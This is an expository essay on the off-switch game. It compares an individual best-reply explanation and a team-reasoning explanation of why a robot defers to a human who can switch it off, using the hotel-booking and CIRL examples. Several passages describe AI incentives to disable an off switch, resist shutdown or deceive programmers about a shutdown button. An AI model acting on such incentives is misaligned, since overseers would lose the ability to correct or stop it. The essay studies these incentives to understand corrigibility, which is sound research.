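# Why the robot defers in the off-switch game: individual calculation or a part in a team

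## The off-switch game and two explanations of deference

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot is considering an action that might help or harm the human, and it does not know which. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set up the model in *The Off-Switch Game* and proved that the robot never loses by waiting if the human chooses rationally.

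There are two ways to explain why this robot waits. The first considers only the robot's own reasoning. The human knows something the robot does not, so the robot does better by letting her decide. The second treats the robot and the human as a team. The best way for them to divide the work is for the robot to propose and the human to decide, so the robot waits because that is its part. In the simplest case, both explanations predict the same behaviour, so we can't tell them apart by observing the robot.

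### Why a machine might resist shutdown

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes the dominant approach in AI as training a system to optimize a fixed reward function. Shutdown usually interferes with that. Stuart Russell, one of the game's four inventors, summarized the problem on a slide hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2017), "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." This holds even if the robot is indifferent to its own existence. If someone unplugs it, the coffee does not arrive, so a plan that includes guarding the plug scores higher than one that leaves the plug exposed.

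The opposite property, corrigibility, is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its operators. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) first defined the idea carefully and set four minimum conditions for it. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

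Soares and colleagues also showed why the obvious fix fails, which is to score the system on its ordinary goal until somebody presses the shutdown button and on a separate shutdown reward afterward. If the shutdown reward is too low, the system gains by putting effort into keeping the button unpressed, for instance by deceiving the programmers. If it is too high, the system gains by getting the button pressed, and might do something alarming to make that happen. The incentive to influence the button disappears only when the system expects the same reward in both cases. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) still describes the shutdown problem in much the same terms, requiring that the agent shut down safely on command, neither block nor force the command, and otherwise pursue its objectives effectively.

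Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors wanted more than indifference. Their robot aims to maximize the human's utility but does not know what that utility is, and the human cannot simply write it down. An attempt to switch the robot off therefore gives it evidence about that utility. Soares and colleagues had already considered uncertainty about the utility function and rejected it as a general solution, arguing that such a system would still resist when its programmers tried to correct how it worked out what they wanted.

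### Rules and payoffs

The game has two players, a robot R and a human H. R is considering one action, a, whose value to H is U_a. Before play begins, U_a is drawn at random from a probability distribution. H sees the value, but R knows only the distribution, which serves as its prior, the probabilities it assigns before H responds.

R moves first and has three choices:

- **a**: carry out the action at once, bypassing H. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
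- **w(a)**: tell H that it would like to do a, and wait. This is what "deferring" means from here on.
- **s**: switch itself off.

If R defers, H has two replies. She can switch R off, or she can let it go ahead, in which case R does a as promised. The outcomes have these values:

| R's move | H would switch R off | H would let R proceed |
|---|---|---|
| w(a): defer | 0 | U_a |
| a: act at once | U_a | U_a |
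| s: switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Shutdown is worth 0 by convention, so U_a measures how much better or worse the action is for H than shutdown. The two columns differ only in the first row, because H's decision affects the outcome only if R lets her decide.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deliberately keep the game simple. They compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract model that stands in for many messier situations, and suggest that at the extreme H could represent the human race and R all AI systems together. The players interact only once. R faces no penalty for disabling the switch, there is no second human whose wishes might conflict with H's, and H's reply is R's only source of further information about U_a. R cannot lie to H about its plans or build a successor without an off switch. The game therefore isolates one part of corrigibility, the willingness to allow shutdown,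 and leaves out most of the rest.

### The hotel booking

Russell illustrates the game with an example that Neth reports. Alice has an AI assistant called Rob, which must decide whether to book her into an expensive hotel. Rob is unsure how she would feel about the stay. Its prior for U_a is uniform between −40 (she would strongly regret the stay) and 60 (she would greatly enjoy it).

If Rob books at once, the expected value is 10, the midpoint of the range. If Rob does nothing, the value is 0. With only those two options, Rob should book.

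If Rob defers, Alice, who knows what the booking is worth to her, approves it when that value is at least 0 and rejects it otherwise. Six tenths of the range lies above 0, so Rob expects approval with probability 0.6. Approved bookings are worth between 0 and 60, or 30 on average, and rejected bookings yield 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, so Rob does better by deferring.

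The gap between 18 and 10 is Rob's incentive to defer, which the literature writes as Δ. In general, Δ is the expected value of deferring minus the expected value of the better of R's other two moves:

Δ = E[π(U_a) · U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}

Here E is the expected value under R's prior, and π(U_a) is the probability that H lets the action proceed when its value to her is U_a. For Alice, π is 1 when U_a is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The original paper's prose describes Δ as the gap between a and the next best option, but its equation and Neth's definition both compare w(a) with the alternatives. R does best to defer when Δ is positive. When Δ is negative, R does better to act or switch itself off, whichever has the higher expected value.

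In the hotel case Δ is 8. A booking made without asking has a 40% chance of being bad, and bad bookings have an average value of −20, so they lower the expected value by 0.4 × 20 = 8. Alice's veto removes this loss while leaving every good booking in place.

### Common payoffs, best replies and joint plans

Rob and Alice receive the same payoff from every outcome, so theirs is a common-payoff game. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Game Theory Course*, put such games at the opposite end of the spectrum from zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The off-switch game takes its shared payoff from a broader framework by the same four researchers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which the robot's payoff is exactly the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Games of this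 general kind are now called assistance games. Hadfield-Menell, interviewed by Filan (2021), describes them as games whose two players share a goal and differ mainly in the information they have.

Rob and Alice can share a payoff and still disagree about what to do. Rob may expect a booking to be worth 10 when Alice knows it is worth −35. The problem is worse if Rob also has reason to think that Alice chooses badly. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues therefore treat the game as non-cooperative in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their view, a robot and a human with different ideas of what is good for the human are in conflict, even if the robot aims only to benefit the human. The game's inventors see it as cooperative, and the conference version of their paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), lists "Cooperative Games" among its keywords.

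A player's best reply is the action that does best given what that player expects the others to do. If Alice approves exactly the bookings she wants, Rob's best reply is to defer, since deferring is worth 18 and the other two moves are worth 10 and 0. Suppose she instead approved six proposals in ten at random, the same rate as before but with no link between her answers and her interests. The average approved booking would then be worth only 10, so deferring would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Rob would do better to book without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that against a human whose decision has no connection with U_a, deferring never beats the better of the other two moves.

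In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. In the hotel case, "Rob defers, and Alice approves the bookings she wants" is an equilibrium because neither could do better by changing strategy alone. The concept assumes that people always make best replies, but Rong and Halpern (2014) point out in *Cooperative Equilibrium* that they often do not. Many people cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, where cooperation is never a best reply.

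There is another equilibrium, in which Rob books without asking and Alice would refuse any proposal. Her policy of refusal does not lower her payoff, because Rob never asks. Rob gets 10 by booking and would get 0 by asking, because she would refuse. Each strategy is therefore a best reply to the other, although both players get 8 less than in the first equilibrium. (This example follows from the payoff table and does not appear in Neth or in the original paper.) If Rob did ask, Alice would have no reason to turn down a room she wanted, so stricter definitions of equilibrium exclude this pair.

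A joint plan is one strategy for each player, assessed together; game theorists call it a strategy profile. To compare joint plans is to ask how the two players do between them, without first fixing what either will do. Some of the plans open to Rob and Alice, with their expected values worked out from the same prior, are these:

| Rob's part | Alice's part, if Rob asks | Value to both |
|---|---|---|
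| Defer | Approve only the bookings she wants | 18 |
| Defer | Approve everything | 10 |
| Defer | Refuse everything | 0 |
| Book at once | Any | 10 |
| Do nothing | Any | 0 |

The plan in the first row is the best available. In the paper on the broader framework, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the best joint plan an optimal policy pair, and describe it as the best that human and robot can achieve if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns her own reward function. They do not call it a solution. A real robot cannot assume that the human will play her half, and if two plans tie for best, the players still have to settle on the same one, a problem the paper leaves for later work. When Filan asked how one should use equilibrium analysis in such games, Hadfield-Menell answered "Carefully," then said that pairs of strategies are the interesting thing to compare, whether or not they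 are in equilibrium.

### The individual reading and the team reading

On the individual reading, R defers because deferring is its best reply to H. R takes H's way of choosing as given, works out the value of each of its three moves, and finds that waiting has the highest value because H's choice carries information about U_a.

On the team reading, R works out which pair of strategies is best for the human and robot together, and defers because that is its part in the pair.

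The individual reading is close to the account given by the game's inventors. In that account, the robot has an incentive to defer because it is uncertain about the human's preferences and she is assumed to be good at acting on them. The team reading borrows from theories of team reasoning. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) summarizes these theories as holding that a team can itself be an agent and that its members can reason towards doing their part in the outcome that is best for all. The paper discusses games with common interests in general. There appears to be no published work that applies team reasoning to the off-switch game, so the team reading has to extend the theory to a new case.

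The plainest difference between the two readings would be that they sometimes lead Rob to different actions. In the hotel case both lead him to defer, because deferring is his best reply to a sensible Alice and also his part in the plan worth 18. Any disagreement would have to arise in another case, perhaps one in which Rob doubts that Alice will do her part.

They could also agree on every action and still give different reasons for it. The difference matters to a designer, who has to build one kind of reasoning or the other into the machine. A robot that works out its best reply needs to predict what H will do, whereas one that looks for the best joint plan needs to know what H could do and have some reason to expect her to do her part.

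The difference between the two explanations might instead appear only when one of the game's simplifying assumptions fails. Alice may make mistakes, Rob may know something about the hotel that she does not, or Rob's prior may be badly wrong. Any of these can change the value of deferring. On the individual reading, Rob has a reason to wait exactly when Δ is positive. The consequences are less clear on the team reading, because a change in Alice also changes the value of every joint plan that relies on her judgment. They depend largely on whether Rob may work out the best plan again each time or must keep to the part it already has.

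## Deference as the best reply of an uncertain individual

The best support for the individual reading is the original paper's central theorem, that R never loses by waiting for a rational H. Its short proof uses only the payoffs and the definition of Δ.

### Vetoes and approvals

Deferring yields U_a with probability π(U_a), when H lets the action proceed, and 0 otherwise. The incentive to defer compares the average of this with the better of R's other two moves:

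Δ = E[π(U_a) · U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}

Subtracting the larger of two numbers leaves the smaller difference, so Δ is also the smaller of these two gains:

- **The gain from deferring instead of acting** is E[π(U_a) · U_a] − E[U_a], which equals E[−U_a · (1 − π(U_a))]. Since 1 − π(U_a) is the probability that H switches R off, this is the harm her vetoes prevent, minus any good they block.
- **The gain from deferring instead of switching off** is E[π(U_a) · U_a], the expected value of what she approves.

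In *The Off Switch*, a set of slides on the same work, Hadfield-Menell calls R's gain from deferring rather than acting an incentive for corrigibility, and its gain from deferring rather than switching itself off an incentive for functionality. Without the first incentive, R bypasses its overseer, and without the second it shuts itself down and is useless.

### The theorem for a rational human

A rational H approves the action when U_a is at least 0 and vetoes it otherwise, so π(U_a) is always 1 or 0. By Theorem 1 of the original paper, Δ is never negative when H is rational, and it is strictly positive if R also gives some probability to U_a being positive and some to its being negative. In that case, deferring is R's only best move.

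The proof goes as follows.

1. A rational H vetoes only harmful actions. The gain from deferring instead of acting is therefore the probability that the action is harmful, multiplied by the average size of the harm. Neither factor can be negative.
2. She approves only actions worth at least 0. The gain from deferring instead of switching off is therefore the probability that the action is beneficial, multiplied by the average benefit. This cannot be negative either.
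3. Δ is the smaller of these two gains, so it is at least 0.
4. If R thinks harm and benefit are both possible, both gains are above 0, and so is Δ.

In the hotel example the two gains are 8 and 18, and the smaller is the Δ found earlier.

The same conclusion follows without any averaging. If U_a is positive, H approves, so deferring yields the same as acting and more than switching off. If U_a is negative, H vetoes, so deferring yields 0, the same as switching off and more than acting. Deferring is at least as good as either alternative whatever U_a turns out to be, so no prior can make it a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute much the same reasoning to R. If H lets it go ahead, the action must be good for her, and if she stops it, the action must have been bad, so R loses nothing by deferring.

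The prior does affect how much R gains by deferring. In Neth's second version of the hotel case, Rob's prior is uniform between −10 and 90, so Rob is 90% sure Alice would like the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40 and deferring 40.5. The table below compares this case with the first and adds three priors of the same width, calculated the same way.

| Rob's prior for U_a | Book at once | Do nothing | Defer | Δ |
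|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60 to 40 | −10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| −50 to 50 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 to 110 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Rob gains most from asking when booking and doing nothing look equally good. The gain shrinks as one option looks increasingly better than the other, and it disappears once Rob is sure the booking is worth having. Greater uncertainty increases the gain. If the average stays at 10 but the range widens to run from −90 to 110, Δ rises from 8 to 20.25. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot both effects for normal priors.

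The table is also symmetric, since a prior from −60 to 40 gives the same Δ as its mirror image from −40 to 60. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that this symmetry holds for any prior, provided H is as likely to approve an action worth x as to veto one worth −x. If R could not ask, it would book under the prior from −40 to 60 and do nothing under the other.

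### A robot that is certain

Suppose R has no doubt that U_a equals some number u. The expectations drop out, and the formula becomes

Δ = π(u) · u − max{u, 0}

If u is positive, this is −u · (1 − π(u)). If u is negative, it is u · π(u). Neither expression can exceed 0. The first reaches 0 only if H is sure to approve, and the second only if she is sure to veto. A robot that is certain of u therefore defers only if H never errs, which is Corollary 1 of the original paper. If Rob is certain that the booking is worth 10, and Alice mistakenly refuses one such booking in twenty, asking is worth 9.5 on average, so Rob books without asking.

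(The equation printed in the paper, in both the preprint and the conference version, has its two branches interchanged. It assigns −U_a · (1 − π) to negative values and U_a · π to the others. Read that way, Δ could never be negative and the corollary would fail. Swapping the branches back fixes it.)

If a robot is certain of its reward function, Δ is 0 even when H is flawless. The robot neither gains nor loses by leaving the off switch alone, so the slightest doubt about H's judgment is enough to make it prefer not to defer. A conventional AI agent is in this position because it takes its reward function for granted.

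### Why uncertainty is not enough

Uncertainty alone does not explain why R defers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to a well-known fact about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of planning. An agent that is unsure of its reward function, and cannot learn more about it, acts exactly as it would if the reward were known to equal its average. With nobody to ask, Rob treats the uncertain hotel as a hotel worth 10.

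Asking H changes this only if her answer depends on U_a. To show why, the paper replaces H with a chance node, a point in the game where a random event decides what happens next. Suppose this event lets the action proceed with a fixed probability p, whatever U_a is. Deferring is then worth

p · E[U_a] + (1 − p) · 0

This is a weighted average of R's expected utility from acting and its utility from switching off, so deferring never beats the better of those two moves. It can tie if E[U_a] is 0, or if p is 1 or 0, which makes deferring the same as acting or switching off, respectively. In the paper's example, a robot that expects lightning to strike its power supply at random has no reason to leave the supply exposed.

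Hadfield-Menell uses this model in his slides to explain the problem Soares and colleagues found with fixed shutdown rewards. A designer includes an off switch because she does not yet know whether she will want to use it, but fixed rewards commit the robot to a preference in advance. The value of leaving the switch available falls between the reward for shutdown and the reward for carrying on, so the robot would almost always rather disable the switch or shut itself down. On his account, the robot has to evaluate a shutdown differently when the human chooses it.

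A little algebra shows how much her choice contributes. For any H, whether rational or not, the value of deferring splits into two parts:

E[π(U_a) · U_a] = E[π(U_a)] · E[U_a] + Cov(π(U_a), U_a)

The covariance, Cov, measures how far H's approval and the value of the action rise and fall together. In the hotel case the first part is 6, the value found earlier for random approval at Alice's usual rate. Deferring to her is worth 18, so the remaining 12 comes from the link between her answers and what is good for her. If the link is broken, the covariance is 0 and only the chance-node value remains. (The paper's second theorem works this out for normal priors and humans who make mistakes.)

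### Asking as a way of learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their argument "exactly analogous" to the theorem that information has non-negative expected value. According to the theorem, someone who can look at free evidence before making a choice can expect to do at least as well as she would by choosing straight away, because she can ignore what she sees.

Alice's answer is evidence of this kind. If she approves, Rob's estimate of the booking rises from 10 to 30, and Rob would want to book. If she refuses, it falls to −20, and Rob would want to leave it. In each case Alice has already chosen what Rob would choose after hearing from her, so Rob loses nothing by letting her answer decide the matter. The information in her answer is worth 8, the same as Δ. (Neth shows that learning H's answer and deferring to it come apart once her answers can mislead.)

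Neth also notes that I. J. Good's 1967 version of the theorem assumes the person choosing maximizes expected utility. It assumes that obtaining the evidence changes neither her options nor her utility function, a condition that might fail if Rob's proposal changed what Alice wanted. Finally, it assumes she is certain to update by conditionalization, replacing her probability for each hypothesis with its probability given the evidence.

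Neth doubts that an AI agent would meet these conditions. Conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, and a physical system has reason to suspect that its updating will sometimes go wrong. This suspicion can make it rational to refuse free information. A decision rule that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can also make refusal rational, because evidence is sometimes misleading.

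These doubts are most serious if R hears H's answer and then decides for itself. If her answer takes effect automatically and she never errs, the case-by-case argument for deferring still works. R doesn't need to assign probabilities or update them. It only needs to avoid any move that is sometimes worse than another and never better.

### Evidence from the literature

The original paper studies what incentive an agent has to let a human switch it off, and in his slides Hadfield-Menell writes of designing "incentive schemes" for artificial agents. In the interview with Filan, he explained that the game lets the robot bypass H because one cannot measure an incentive for oversight unless the robot could do without oversight.

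This calculation treats H as a fixed policy π, which maps the value of the action to a probability of approval and does not depend on R's strategy. *AssistanceZero*, a 2025 paper on solving larger assistance games, defines a best response in the same way, as the assistant policy that maximizes the shared return against a fixed human policy. When Δ is positive, deferring is R's best response in this sense.

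Wängberg and colleagues object that the original analysis is "not fully game-theoretic", since it allows for an irrational H while game theory assumes rational players. They make H rational but give her a random utility function, so a choice that the original analysis would count as an error becomes a correct choice by someone who wants the opposite. Their robot still compares asking with not asking, based on its beliefs about her.

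The paper's summary, Remark 1, traces the incentive to defer to the agent's uncertainty about another actor's preferences and its assumption that this actor is good at choosing in line with them. Both concern what R believes about H, not a plan that the two share, although the remark calls the agent "cooperative".

Agrawal and colleagues go furthest in treating deference as an individual's decision. They keep the name "game" out of respect for the original, but write that "the agent is the sole decision-maker in our analysis". The agent's calculation represents the human as a probability model. They call an agent corrigible if it values waiting at least as highly as acting or switching off.

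The formula supports the individual reading because it does not require H to be a person. Suppose a sensor could measure U_a and cut R's power whenever the value was negative. It would have the same π as a rational H, so R would have the same Δ and the same reason to leave the sensor connected. This is consistent with the paper's claim that H is not an ordinary part of the environment, because the chance-node argument rules out only an H whose choice is independent of U_a, and the sensor's choice depends on U_a.

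Other evidence points away from the individual reading. The paper calls the off-switch game a "cooperative, two-player game", and in the slides the thing to optimize is a pair of policies, one for each player. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a 2026 paper on assistance games, describes solving such a game as finding a "team strategy". The individual reading fits the original paper's calculation of Δ very closely, but it fits the framework behind that calculation less well.

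### What the reading explains and what it costs

One attraction of the individual reading is that R needs no special motive to accept shutdown, such as valuing obedience or respecting H's authority. In the payoff table, a booking is worth the same whether Alice approved it or R made it without her knowledge. R asks because asking leads to better bookings on average.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also treats human interference as a credible signal that changes the agent's beliefs about what will happen if it does not shut down. But it argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences would probably not be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, even if everything afterward were the same. R has no such concern, so a designer who relies on the individual reading does not have to work out how to build one in.

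Unlike a theory on which R simply obeys, this reading also predicts when deference will weaken. R's incentive to defer shrinks as one option looks increasingly better to R than the other, as R becomes less uncertain, or as H's answers become a less reliable guide to her interests.

But the same features make deference depend on R's beliefs. Agrawal and colleagues note that their analysis uses only the agent's beliefs about the action's value, never its true value. If R is wrongly certain that an action is good, it has no positive incentive to ask, however bad the action really is. Filan calls this "calculated deference" and told Hadfield-Menell that it made him nervous because it might be brittle if the AI is wrong about what he wants. He would have preferred a robot that does as he asks even when it thinks he is making a mistake.

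Hadfield-Menell replied that, within the model, calculated deference does better than always deferring. This is nearly true by definition, because always deferring is one of the policies a calculating robot could choose, and by the robot's own estimate, having other options cannot make it do worse. The reply does not address Filan's worry that the estimate itself could be wrong.

Deference may also fade with time. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that in a repeated version of the game, R's uncertainty about the objective falls as it learns. He added that if a designer had set up the inference correctly and R had truly resolved its uncertainty, there would arguably be no need for an off switch. But preferences can drift, which would give R something new to learn.

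"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges a related limitation. If R had some source of information about H's preferences other than her reply, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead. On this reading, R values the switch only as a means of getting information.

The argument so far assumes an agent that calculates expected utilities and acts on them. Neth grants this for the sake of argument but observes that nothing in current approaches to AI, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a decision rule. Hadfield-Menell himself told Filan that he expected the field to move away from building fully optimal Bayesian agents. Applying Theorem 1 to a trained system would first require evidence that the system chooses roughly as R does.

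## Deference as one's part in the best joint plan

In the formula for Δ, Alice's way of choosing is fixed. On the team reading, Rob first works out how the two of them should divide the decision, and then what to do itself.

This way of reasoning comes from a small literature in economics and philosophy on how people cooperate. Much of it starts from a game so easy to play that the problem is hard to see at first.

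### The Hi-Lo game

Two players each choose "high" or "low" without communicating. They both receive the same payoff, so each cell of the table needs only one number.

| | Second player chooses high | Second player chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses high | 2 | 0 |
| First player chooses low | 0 | 1 |

Thomas Schelling introduced the game, and Michael Bacharach, who developed one of the main theories of team reasoning, named it Hi-Lo. Almost everybody chooses high. *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2006) describes an experiment in which 56 students faced two versions of the game. High paid ten times as much as low in one version and a ninth more in the other. In each version, 54 of the 56 students chose high.

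Best-reply reasoning does not show that they should do this. Each player's best reply is to match the other's choice, so both choosing high and both choosing low are equilibria. The first player should choose high if she expects the second to choose high. But he has a reason to choose high only if he expects her to, and she has not yet found a reason. Gold and Colman call this a vicious circle. Assuming that both players are perfectly rational and know this about each other doesn't help, because a rational player who expected the other to choose low would also choose low.

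Gold and Colman argue that a player can't justify choosing high by assuming the other player is equally likely to choose high or low. On that assumption, high is better because it is worth 1 on average and low is worth ½. But if this argument were sound, the other player would follow it too and would be certain to choose high, which contradicts the assumption. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten instead proposed a further axiom, that rational players choose the equilibrium that gives everyone the highest payoff. The axiom gives the right answer but doesn't explain why it is right, and Harsanyi later abandoned it.

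Theories of limited reasoning do predict that players choose high. If the least sophisticated players choose at random, and each level above gives its best reply to the level below, then everyone above the bottom level chooses high. This might accurately describe how people think, but it would be strange if game theory could explain such an obvious choice only by assuming that somebody is reasoning badly.

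### From the best plan to one's own part

A team reasoner replaces the question "What should I do?" with "What should we do?" She looks for the combination of actions that is best for the group and does her part in it. In Hi-Lo the best combination is for both players to choose high, so she chooses high and does not first have to predict what the other player will do.

Gold and Sugden set this out as an argument with premises. Slightly simplified, and with V standing for the group's payoff, it runs as follows:

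1. I am a member of this group.
2. Every member identifies with the group, which means thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective.
3. Every member wants V to be as high as possible.
4. One joint plan gives a higher V than any other.
5. Therefore, I should do my part in that plan.

Premises 2 to 4 must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. If the group has only one member, the argument becomes ordinary individual reasoning, so Gold and Sugden regard individual rationality as a special case of their theory.

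The last step, from the group's plan to the individual's part, needs some defence. Bacharach thought it was a matter of logic. If I believe that we should pass each other on the left, I must also believe that I should pass you on the left. Gold (2014), in *Team reasoning and cooperation*, points out that not everyone accepts the logical rule behind this, but argues that standard decision theory has the same gap. It still has to explain why a person should act on her interests over her whole life when they conflict with what she wants at the moment.

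### When people reason as a team

The argument applies only to people who already identify with the group, and theorists disagree about how people come to do so.

For Bacharach, whether someone reasons as a team member depends on a psychological process outside their control. They see a decision either as a problem "for me" or as a problem "for us". Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, compare this to the picture that looks like either a goblet or two faces, but never both at once. Bacharach expected the "us" frame to come to mind more often when the players could get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than some other outcome, and less often when one player could profit by double-crossing the other. Belonging to the same social group and meeting face to face can also encourage the "us" frame. Because it may not come to mind, his theory includes a probability, ω,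 that any given player will reason as a team member.

Robert Sugden treats team reasoning as something a person chooses to endorse. She needs to see a benefit for everyone involved and to have some assurance that the others will reason the same way. A public announcement or long experience of other people's behaviour could provide that assurance. Gold and Sugden compare her endorsement to ratifying a treaty that comes into force only when enough other countries have ratified it. Bacharach's team reasoner may cooperate without such assurance and find that the other player has taken advantage of her.

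Gold separates three steps in both Sugden's and Bacharach's theories. A person has to notice that the group could act together, then see the group's goal as a reason for her own choice, and then act on that reason. In Sugden's theory she moves from one step to the next by making decisions, whereas in Bacharach's these moves result from psychological processes.

Neither of them thinks that rationality requires anyone to join a team. The philosopher Susan Hurley disagreed, arguing that if a group could achieve more of what I want than I could alone, I should reason as a member of that group. Gold and Colman doubt this argument. Once we accept that groups can be agents, we need a reason to judge the matter by the individual's goals rather than the group's, and they think this reason would have to come from morality.

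These theories concern people, who may or may not come to see themselves as part of a group. A designer could settle the question in advance for a robot by programming it to search for the best joint plan. This would satisfy Rob's half of premise 2, but whether Alice's half holds would still depend on her.

### The hotel booking as a joint plan

Gold and Sugden do not discuss robots, but their argument applies easily to the hotel case. The group is Rob and Alice, and V is the value of the outcome to Alice, which is already both players' payoff in the game.

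Next, Rob ranks the joint plans. The best of those compared earlier, worth 18, is for Rob to wait and for Alice to stop the booking only when U_a is negative. The worst possible plan, worth −8, is for Rob to ask and for Alice to approve only the bookings she would regret.

No cleverer plan could beat 18, because the best plan already secures whichever is higher, U_a or 0, for every possible value of U_a.

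Each player can now work out their part in the joint plan. Rob proposes and waits, and Alice decides. Their parts differ because only Alice knows U_a. A plan can make her action depend on whether U_a is positive or negative, but it has to give Rob the same instruction in both cases.

Premise 4 requires a single best plan, and there isn't always one. If Rob is sure the booking is worth having, asking first and booking immediately tie for best, and the argument doesn't determine which one Rob should choose.

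Like the players in Hi-Lo, Rob and Alice have a worse equilibrium. In theirs, which is worth 10, Rob never asks because Alice would refuse. A Hi-Lo player who abandons low on her own gets nothing, so each player is stuck there until the other moves. Alice, however, can give up her policy of refusal without lowering her payoff, and Rob can expect a rational Alice to do so if it asks.

An individual reasoner who trusts Alice to choose sensibly therefore reaches the plan worth 18 without team reasoning. The best argument for team reasoning is that it solves a problem that best replies cannot, but that problem does not arise in the simplest off-switch game. We have to look for it in assistance games where Alice's actions do more than approve or stop a proposal.

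### One planner for two players

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader framework behind the off-switch game, the human and robot can act many times. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, but only the human sees θ, a parameter that describes what she values. A player's policy is a rule for choosing an action based on everything that player has seen so far.

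Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the search for the best pair of policies can become a planning problem for one imaginary actor, called a coordinator. It works like this:

1. The coordinator sees whatever both players can see, but not θ.
2. At each step it gives the robot an action. It gives the human a rule that says what to do for each possible value of θ.
3. The human applies the rule to the true θ and acts.
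4. The coordinator knows the rule, so her action is evidence about θ. It updates its beliefs and issues new instructions.

For any pair of policies, the coordinator has a policy that achieves the same total reward. In the hotel case, one round of instructions is enough, and it gives Rob and Alice the same parts as before.

The reduction also makes planning much easier. When several actors have private information, a planner generally has to track everything each of them might have observed, and the number of possibilities grows very quickly. In a CIRL game, θ is the only private information, so the coordinator needs to consider only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where S is the set of world states and Θ is the set of possible values of θ. If the booking could be worth any whole number from −40 to 60, there would be 101 hidden states for each world state. The reduction also implies that at least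 one of the best pairs of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ.

The coordinator's problem is very close to the team reasoner's question. In both, the human's policy is part of what has to be worked out, so neither starts from a prediction of what she will do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier model of assistance in which the human is part of the robot's environment. In their approach, she takes part in "a decision problem that both actors collectively solve".

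Still, the theorem does not give two separate players a reason to follow the coordinator's plan. Team reasoning is an attempt to supply one.

### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

The CIRL paper also shows what goes wrong when a designer fixes the human's behaviour in advance. Many methods for learning from people assume that the human acts as an expert would if no robot were watching. But as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe, a person teaching somebody to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and point out where the spare supplies are than to make a cup as efficiently as possible.

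They prove the point with an example that Hadfield-Menell (2021) works through in more detail in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The human goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each.

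An expert working alone makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips whenever it is above. If the robot expects this and sees two staples, it concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5. It does best to act on the average of that range, 0.25, so it makes 90 staples.

Now suppose θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples only slightly better. If she behaves like an expert, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own work is worth only 1, but the robot takes this as a sign that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's. Making one of each is her best choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

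Averaged over all values of θ, the expert's policy and the robot's reply to it are worth 69, and the teaching policy raises this to about 69.3. The improvement is small because teaching matters only when θ is near the middle of its range. These averages and the figures in the table below follow from the payoffs in the example.

Hadfield-Menell also tested teaching on a simulated grid where some squares were worth more than others. A simulated human steered for the first half of the time, then the robot started from a random square and acted alone. In one illustration, an expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned where that square was but little else. A teacher visited both valuable areas. In tests with 3 and 10 landscape features, robots that learned from the teacher estimated the rewards more accurately and lost less reward afterwards.

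These results count against treating the human's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell says his own earlier models, which treat it that way, are useful but may be wrong in important respects. He prefers to see the human as a strategic actor whose policy can depend on the robot's. But the results do not show that anyone has to reason as a team. The human who makes one staple and one paperclip is choosing her own best response to a robot whose learning method she understands.

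Team reasoning is useful here because the same demonstrations could have followed a different code. In the direct code, two staples mean "make staples". In a reversed code, two paperclips mean "make staples", two staples mean "make paperclips", and one of each still means "make both". If both players use the same code, neither gains by switching alone. The table gives the average value of each combination.

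| | Robot reads the direct code | Robot reads the reversed code |
|---|---|---|
| Human uses the direct code | 69.3 | 24.8 |
| Human uses the reversed code | 23.9 | 68.3 |

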